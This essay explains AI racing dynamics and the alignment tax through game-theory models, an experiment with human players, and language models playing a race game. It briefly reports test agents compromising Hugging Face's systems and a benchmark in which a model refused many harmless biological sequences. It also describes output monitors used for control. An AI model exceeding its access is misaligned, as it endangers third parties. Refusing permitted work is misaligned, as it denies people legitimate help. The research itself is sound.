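# Racing dynamics and the alignment tax: the case for coordinating before solving alignment

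## What does the argument for coordination before alignment say?

*Alignment* here means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The *alignment tax* is the extra money and time developers need to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one of the same kind, along with any performance lost by doing so. Many people who work on AI safety worry that companies and states cannot bear this tax while competing with one another. Some of them conclude that governments, or the companies themselves, have to restrain the competition before alignment work can succeed.

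Suppose a company has finished training a new model and can release it today. Its safety staff want three more months to check whether the model deceives users, retrain it to fix the faults they find, and build monitoring. A rival will release a comparable model today regardless. If the first company waits, the rival will spend those months signing up large customers and learning from how they use the product, and the market may settle on the rival's model. If the first company doesn't wait, the public gets two hastily tested models instead of one. But if both companies had to wait three months, neither would fall behind the other by waiting.

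The pressure on the first company is an example of *racing dynamics*, in which rivals move faster or spend less on safety because each expects the others to do so. *Coordination* means that the rivals decide together how fast to go or how much safety work to do, instead of each guessing what the others will do. A *common rule* is a limit or standard that binds every competitor, whether it comes from a law, a treaty or an agreement among firms. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, tells nearly the same story about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but with six months of extra testing instead of three. It proposes the same remedy, arguing that safety stops being a disadvantage if every developer faces the same rules.

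### How large the tax could be

In their reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, markovial and Dakara count developers' time, extra computation and reduced performance as part of the alignment tax, along with financial cost. At 0 percent, "No Tax", the aligned system gives up nothing, so no developer has a reason to release the unaligned one. At 100 percent, "Max Tax", nobody knows how to build a safe system of that capability, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. They expect the real figure to lie somewhere in between. The percentages are more illustrative than measured, because there is no agreed unit for adding up a month's delay, a larger computing bill and a less useful model.

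What coordination would have to achieve depends on where the tax lies on this range. In the middle, developers can make a system safe by spending more time and money, and a common rule gets all of them to do so. At 100 percent, they have no known way to make the system safe, so a rule could only stop them from building it while researchers looked for one. Rivals would have to give up far more than they would in a three-month wait.

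Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, made an early estimate of how much time alignment adds in *Aligning an AGI Adds Significant Development Time* (2017). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the first project needs one year, the careful one needs at least eighteen months, and if the first needs six years, the careful one needs at least eight.

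He supports this by analogy. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding. Engineers who don't know which part will fail have to strengthen all of them. These are decent reasons to expect some delay, but they come from other fields, and nobody has ever run the careful project in the comparison. The estimate also concerns extremely powerful future systems, so we can't use it to measure the burden that safety places on the makers of current ones.

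### The argument in steps

Stated as premises and a conclusion, with the question on which each depends, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Safety has a cost.** What do safety measures cost developers now, and will they cost more as systems grow more capable?
2. **The cost weakens the competitive position of whoever pays it.** Does it matter whether the cost is money or time, and how large must it be before a developer can't afford it?
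3. **Competitors will not bear that loss alone.** Can rivals hold back without a binding agreement? Has competition in fact made companies cut safety, or can it push safety standards up?
4. **A common rule would remove the loss.** Does this still hold when the companies belong to countries that are racing each other?
5. **So somebody must restrain competition first.** Does "first" follow, even if everything above it is true?

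Few people dispute that developers have to give something up to make AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, though it supports this with an unpublished paper from 2022. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a fuller account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI. A careful developer pays for curating data, for testing and for research into the system's effects on society. It may lose the advantages of being first. It may also have to accept worse performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or give up a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

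The step from cost to competitive loss depends on whether safety and capability draw on the same resources. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common view that the two are substitutes and that the alignment tax slows development by using up computation and time. Askell and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that the company could speed up development more by spending the same money elsewhere. Their argument therefore holds even if safety work speeds development up a little, as it may well do. If a safety measure is the best available way to improve the product, it causes no competitive loss and does not need a rule to require it.

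The argument has to assume that competitors will bear some loss alone, but less than safety requires. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

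Finally, a common rule removes only the losses it covers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competing AI companies. In its calibration, the racing companies run a 75.0 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote a 25 percent share to safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, while coordinating on the pace of development lowers it to 4.1 percent. These levels depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The gap is still informative, because companies that all meet the same safety requirement can keep racing with their remaining resources.

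### Where the argument comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how a race erodes safety, in which teams can reach AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. It looks for the *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone, and suggests that agreements might let the teams move away from a dangerous one. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

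Askell and colleagues then asked under what conditions rivals would cooperate. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety; the companies may go on competing over everything else. In the opening example, to cooperate is to wait three months. Let *p* be the probability, in the first company's judgement, that its rival will wait too. Let *a* be the value to the first company if both wait, *b* if it waits and the rival doesn't, *c* if it releases while the rival waits, and *d* if both release at once. Waiting is the better choice when

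*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Rearranging gives *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The left side is what the company gains by waiting alongside its rival, and the right side is what it loses by waiting alone, each multiplied by its probability. Five things can make waiting more favourable.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Something that brings it about |
|---|---|---|
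| High trust | *p* rises | Companies open their plans and conduct to inspection |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Companies share solutions to safety problems |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts hold companies liable for the harm they cause |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Regulators fine every company that cuts corners |

Some made-up numbers show why the distinction between trust and payoffs matters. Let *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. The company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait, so a credible promise might be enough. If *c* rises to 12, because being alone on the market is now worth more than a safe joint launch, trust no longer helps. The company does better by releasing whatever the rival does, and so does the rival if its payoffs are the same. This is the prisoner's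 dilemma, which people who want a common rule usually have in mind. A fine of 5 for releasing without the extra three months of work would lower *c* to 7 and *d* to −1, making it better to wait whatever the rival does. Much of the disagreement about voluntary restraint is therefore about whether trust could be enough for real companies, as in the first example, or whether their payoffs would have to change, as in the second.

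Competition alone does not force companies to sacrifice safety. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason these companies don't sacrifice safety to do so is that regulation, liability and customers penalize failures. These forces are weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and often its developers can't either. A model may harm people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

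The paper is more tentative than its later reputation as a statement of the problem might suggest. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first but acknowledges that there may be none, since followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that followers often do better. It describes itself as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. It also notes that a single round of the game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward each other for restraint and punish those that don't show it. In other ways cooperation may be harder than the game implies, because real agreements are seldom clear enough for everyone to tell who has broken them, and a company may neglect safety without deciding to.

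### A weak conclusion and a strong one

In an April 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Christiano separated two ways of dealing with the tax, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by finding aligned versions of the rest. A smaller tax requires less persuasion or coordination. If better tools cut the three months of safety work to one week, the first company might do the work with no rule and no promise from its rival.

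If safety carries an alignment tax, if the tax puts whoever bears it at a disadvantage, if rivals therefore invest too little in safety, and if a common rule would remove that disadvantage, then coordination helps. Askell and colleagues go no further than this weak conclusion. The strong conclusion, that alignment work cannot succeed until somebody has restrained competition, needs two more premises: that the tax is too large for any competitor to bear while the race lasts, and that research done during the race can't reduce it enough in time. A tax of 2 percent would satisfy all four of the original premises without supporting the strong conclusion.

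Both versions appear in *Pacing the Frontier*. The joint statement is close to the weak version, since its signatories ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing down in case the world needs them. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, added a personal comment much closer to the strong version: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he denies that the steps of his plan must come in strict order.

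The case for coordinating first depends heavily on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* treats a global moratorium as a way to gain time for alignment and other defences, but favours gradual, cooperative development if alignment is easy and the most powerful systems are still a long way off. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the objection that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because more powerful systems give researchers better material to study and may eventually do some of the research themselves. If that is right, a rule that slows AI development also slows alignment work, and a year's delay gives researchers less than a year's worth of progress. The two tasks can also overlap, since companies that share safety research are coordinating and working on alignment at the same time.

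## Why would a developer that values safety cut it?

A developer can believe that hasty AI development is dangerous, prefer that everyone be careful, and still find that rushing is its best option. The simplest explanation involves only two developers, each making one decision.

### Two developers, one decision

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, are close to building a very powerful system. Each decides whether to be careful or to cut its safety work. If both make the same decision, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one cuts its safety work, it is certain to finish first. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a winner that cut its safety work has a fixed probability of causing one that ruins both developers. Each values its own success at 100, its rival's success at 20 and a disaster at 0.

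| A's choice | B's choice | A's average payoff if cutting brings a 20% risk of disaster | A's average payoff if cutting brings a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Cuts | Careful | 80 | 50 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 48 | 30 |
| Careful | Cuts | 16 | 10 |

If both developers are careful, for instance, A gets 100 half the time and 20 the other half, which averages 60. If only A cuts safety and the risk is 20 percent, A has an 80 percent chance of getting 100.

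At a risk of 20 percent, A does better by cutting safety whether B is careful (80 against 60) or not (48 against 16). The same is true for B, so both cut safety and each ends up with 48, when each would have had 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both developers care about avoiding disaster and judge its likelihood correctly.

At 50 percent, A no longer gains by cutting if B is careful, because 50 is less than 60. But if B cuts, A still does better by cutting too (30 against 10). The game now has two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both cut. Game theorists call it a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, trust can keep both developers careful.

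With these payoffs, the switch between the two games happens at a risk of 40 percent. The risk therefore determines whether A would cut first, but not whether it would follow B. Once B is cutting, A faces the same danger whether or not it joins in, so a higher risk reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, and cutting stays three times as good as being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar cancellation in a race where the first country to reach AGI gains decisive dominance over the other.

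The cancellation holds only if two hasty developers are no more dangerous than one. If A's haste added to the danger, matching B would be less attractive, but the added danger would have to be large to keep A careful. In the 50 percent case, the risk would have to rise above 83 percent when both cut safety.

Two people can therefore agree on the structure of the race but disagree about which game it is, because they differ on how dangerous haste is and how much winning is worth. RAND, a US research organisation, weighed the perceived benefit to a country of moving first against perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. It suggested that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the usual case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but they reject the payoffs it assumes.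 They argue that people who favour racing overestimate what the winner gains, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Real developers also choose how much safety work to do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of precaution, and they calculate how far teams will cut it. They describe the race with four quantities.

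- *Capability* (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- The *safety level* (*s*) runs from 0, for no precautions at all, to 1, for complete safety.
- The *score* is capability minus safety level, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- *Enmity* (*e*) is how much a team dislikes a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

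The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to firms, defines capability more concretely as how quickly a firm could develop the technology if it took no precautions.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The best team wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses the safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going more than Δ below that level, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the second team. The second team therefore holds back as long as

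*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5. The stronger team starts with a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.4. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the stronger team win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it cuts safety. The teams then take turns cutting slightly to get ahead, until the stronger team is down to 0.6. At that point the weaker team could get no more than 0.3 by overtaking, and it gets 0.3 by letting the other win, so the cutting stops. The stronger team wins, with a 40 percent risk of disaster.

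If both teams had taken every precaution, the stronger team would still have won, and both would have been better off. The stronger team's payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.6, and the weaker team's would have been 0.5 instead of 0.3.

Higher enmity raises the risk. If *e* were 1 in the same race, the winner's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70 percent. In the two-developer table, where a rival's success is worth 20 out of 100, the enmity is 0.8. If each developer valued the other's success at 60, the enmity would be 0.4, and any risk above 20 percent would stop either from cutting safety first.

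If the two best teams are exactly equal, Δ is 0 and any enmity between them leads the winner to take no precautions. They are like two shops that sell the same product and undercut each other until neither makes a profit. This result assumes that the teams know each other's capabilities exactly and can respond to the smallest difference, so it isn't a forecast for two closely matched companies. It is more believable that, in general, a developer with a comfortable lead has more room to take precautions than one with a rival just behind it.

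### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Writing in 2013, they thought the second case described AI research fairly well, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, must weigh two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and taking victory from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* among *n* equal teams. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and its precautions matter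 only if it does.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to races with an enmity of 0.5. When *μ* is 1, abandoning all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When *μ* is 5, skill matters five times as much.

| Risk of disaster when each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
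| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The race is safer when skill matters more, because cutting corners then helps a team less. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team has full information, this is because the best two teams tend to be closer in skill when there are more teams. The average gap between them is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth of *μ* with five.

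The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. The risk is therefore lower with five teams (1.3 percent) than with two (3.0 percent).

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with each other, because they then can't tell when a small cut to safety would win it. This doesn't contradict Askell and colleagues' view that openness helps companies cooperate by building trust, because the two papers are about different information. Askell and colleagues want companies to be able to see whether a rival is keeping up its safety work. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how close their rivals are to winning,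 and they have no way to make an agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The effect of information can also reverse when developers choose more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly decide whether to race or pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that hidden capabilities in that model make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. So the information result is a poor argument for secrecy in general.

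The paper's practical suggestions rest mostly on its other findings. Teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They could merge, which would also leave fewer competitors. Researchers could favour approaches to AI where taking risks brings little advantage.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into safety lowers the risk of what the economists call "doom", but it delays AGI and reduces its own chance of getting there first.

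They find that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole moves some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda attributes the result to firms that "try to outpace one another". The arithmetic of *Racing to the Precipice* suggests a further reason. A firm's own safety work matters most if that firm wins, and each firm is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

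The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, and doom is a loss of 100 for every firm. With few firms in the race, the risk of doom is 40 percent, so building AGI first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Then more firms enter, all of them shift resources to speed, and the risk rises to 60 percent. Building AGI first is now worth −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds it, a firm can expect −60, because it faces the same risk of doom without a chance at the 100. As long as somebody is going to build AGI, each firm is 40 better off building it first.

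This could explain why the leaders of some AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions of dollars to build the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a common rule may be in each company's own interest. The model shows that a sincere warning is compatible with a large investment, but it can't show that any particular warning is sincere.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in this model. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, since they spend part of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous once the market is above the critical size. A government that restricted computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry and improve it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a public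 AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms might then become more cautious too.

If a firm in this model can convincingly commit to slowing down and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, such a commitment achieves nothing, because B would cut safety no matter what A promised. So whether one company's restraint can help depends partly on whether its rivals face an all-or-nothing choice or can adjust their speed by degrees.

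Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. Merging ten companies into five might therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on which model is closer to the truth. No one can say with confidence whether the AI industry is above the critical size in the 2026 paper either, since that depends on how likely doom is and how much firms would lose from it.

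### What people do in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary company in competition with one other participant. The game follows earlier work, including *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of an AI race.

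In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points within the round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

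A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups and kept the other rules the same.

The table shows what a player would earn on average if both players stuck to one choice throughout, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

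| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

If players had to keep to one choice, the races with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent would be stag hunts, in which a player who expects the other to stay Safe does best to stay Safe too. But participants could switch between rounds, which restores the temptation to choose Unsafe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then stays Safe beats a player who always stays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

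Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found practically no difference between the two groups (0.03 standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). They also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant relationship.

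They added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent afterwards. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. The comparison is shaky because 69 percent of this group's participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between groups are no longer significant.

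The paper's title states a finding more confidently than the evidence allows. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind that finding after seeing these results. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than participants who were ahead. After both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But that estimate is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect has the opposite sign.

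The opponent's behaviour was more clearly associated with participants' choices. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. But in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance. Some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

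The experiment also has no group that worked without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a disaster harms every competitor, whoever causes it. In the experiment, a winner's setback doesn't harm the opponent, and a player who finishes behind runs no risk. Participants therefore never had to decide whether to join a race whose dangers they would share anyway, which is the situation that keeps firms racing for a prize with negative value. The experiment can't show whether people who gamble with their own earnings would gamble even more readily when others share the loss, or whether a shared disaster would frighten them into cooperating.

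### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the two-player race and collected 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, but they varied much more than most of the models did. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not reproduce the human mix of strategies.

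It is unclear whether choices like these reflect any understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game itself. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff of a choice 17 percent of the time. They also replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q. Changing the story around the game sometimes shifted the model's behaviour, by up to 34 percentage points, when P stood for Safe, but the same changes made no difference when Q did.

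The effect of falling behind also varied with the model and the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which resembles the human pattern. When the prompt described the company's executive as someone who likes large risks, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

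## Does it matter whether safety costs money or time?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the only downside of safety work for a team is that it slows the team down. In practice, safety work also costs money, and a company that spends an extra $50 million on it doesn't necessarily finish later.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while leading a safety team at OpenAI, separates the effort of aligning a model from the performance lost and the time added before release. The money spent on alignment is worth dividing further, because a developer pays some of it once and some each time a customer uses the system.

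### Four forms of the tax

A *fixed cost* is a safety expense that a developer pays once. It does not grow with use and does not necessarily delay a release. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that OpenAI spent 5 to 20 percent as much on developing InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as it had spent on GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on. This paid for software, computing, researchers and people who rated the model's answers. He thought that most of this effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A fixed cost helps a rival only if the developer would otherwise have used the money to stay ahead.

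Developers pay a *running cost* each time a system is used. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now uses automatic detectors to inspect its most capable models at every step of their output and pass anything suspicious to more expensive investigating systems. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The figure varies a lot between workloads and excludes work that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

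*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how developers can estimate the running cost of filters on a public chatbot. The researchers sampled 1,000 real exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, measured their average length, and calculated how much text each filter would have to read and write. A rival without the filters can charge less or serve more customers with the same chips. Growth makes a fixed cost easier to bear, but it doesn't help with a running cost, which rises with sales.

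A *performance penalty* is the drop in usefulness or capability that a safety measure causes. *BioFirewall* (2026) measures this penalty in a narrow setting, where AI models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and 82.8 percent of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 6.6 percent of the harmless sequences and 76.4 percent of the toxins, so a model can be nearly as cautious about real hazards while losing much less usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the sequences in either group.

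If safety measures make a product perform worse, a rival can overtake it without releasing any earlier. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Alignment can also improve performance. People preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the aligned model had been trained to be helpful.

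Finally, a *delay cost* is what a developer loses when a safety measure delays its system. In the summer of 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. The loss from these pauses depends on what rivals and customers did in the meantime, not just on how long the pauses lasted.

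### One percent of revenue against two months

Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year and has a new model ready. It could spend an extra $120 million on safety, or 1 percent of its annual revenue, and still release the model on the planned date. Or it could choose safety work that costs no money but delays the release by two months, while a rival releases a comparable model. Assume that customers who bring in 3 percent of the developer's original revenue switch to the rival during each month of the delay, at a steady rate. No more customers leave after the release, but those who left stay away for another year.

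During the delay, the developer loses an average of 1.5 percent of its revenue in the first month and 4.5 percent in the second, a total of $60 million. Over the following year it loses 6 percent of $12 billion, or $720 million. The delay therefore costs $780 million, more than six times the one-off expense of $120 million. The delay would also put a developer with a one-month lead a month behind, whereas the one-off expense would leave its lead intact.

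Askell and colleagues assume that a company could always speed up development more by spending its safety money elsewhere, but the $120 million might buy little speed. Suppose the next model takes a year and costs a year's revenue to develop, and that development time shrinks in proportion to spending, which is generous. Spending one percent more would then save about four days.

The result depends much more on whether customers come back. If they all returned on the day the new model came out, the delay would cost only the first $60 million, half as much as the one-off expense. Leike points out that businesses that connect to a model through their own software can easily switch to a competitor. This makes them quick to leave during a delay but also easy to win back.

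There is reason to think some customers would stay away. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) explains that a personal AI agent learns its user's habits, so anyone who switches providers has to start again. A delay does a developer the most harm when many people are choosing their first product and will find it hard to switch later.

### When money is the bigger problem

For a small firm, the expense can do more harm than a delay. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would have to spend 60 percent of it on the same $120 million of safety work. It might have to cancel a training run or spend months looking for investors, so the fixed cost would cause a delay as well. A two-month delay with no added expense might do it little harm, since it has few existing customers to lose, as long as it could pay its staff in the meantime.

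In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, every firm is short of resources in this sense, so any spending on safety slows it down. This fits a start-up with a fixed budget better than a large company that can borrow. The difference also matters when designing a common rule, because expensive audits would burden small firms most, while a compulsory waiting period would most affect firms with a lot of sales at stake.

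Money is also the bigger problem if the release has to wait for something other than safety work. A developer may not have enough chips to offer its new model to customers until a data centre opens in three months. Two months of testing would then not delay the release, but the developer would still have to pay the testers.

Safety staff can also do some of their work while others continue development. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluation while its largest run was on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but did not state how many days the interruptions added. A two-week pause can delay a release by less than two weeks if staff use the time for work they would have had to do anyway, but it can also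 cause a longer delay because restarting takes time. In mid-August, OpenAI still had many workloads waiting to move to more secure systems.

### Turning one cost into another

Extra staff and computing power can shorten a delay when the work divides into parts that people can do in parallel. Suppose a safety programme takes one team twelve weeks, with eight weeks spent on tests that several teams could share and four on retraining the model and checking the result. Two teams would finish in eight weeks and four teams in six. No number of teams could finish in less than four, because nobody can check the retrained model before it exists.

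The work Leike describes has many such steps. Staff collected examples of good answers and trained the model on them. They then collected people's judgements of which answers were better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, used its predictions to train the first model further, and had people evaluate the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. Later models needed only about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and software, so an earlier fixed cost had shortened the later delay. Leike didn't expect this saving to last, because he thought more capable models would do work that people struggle to judge, and that aligning them would require new methods.

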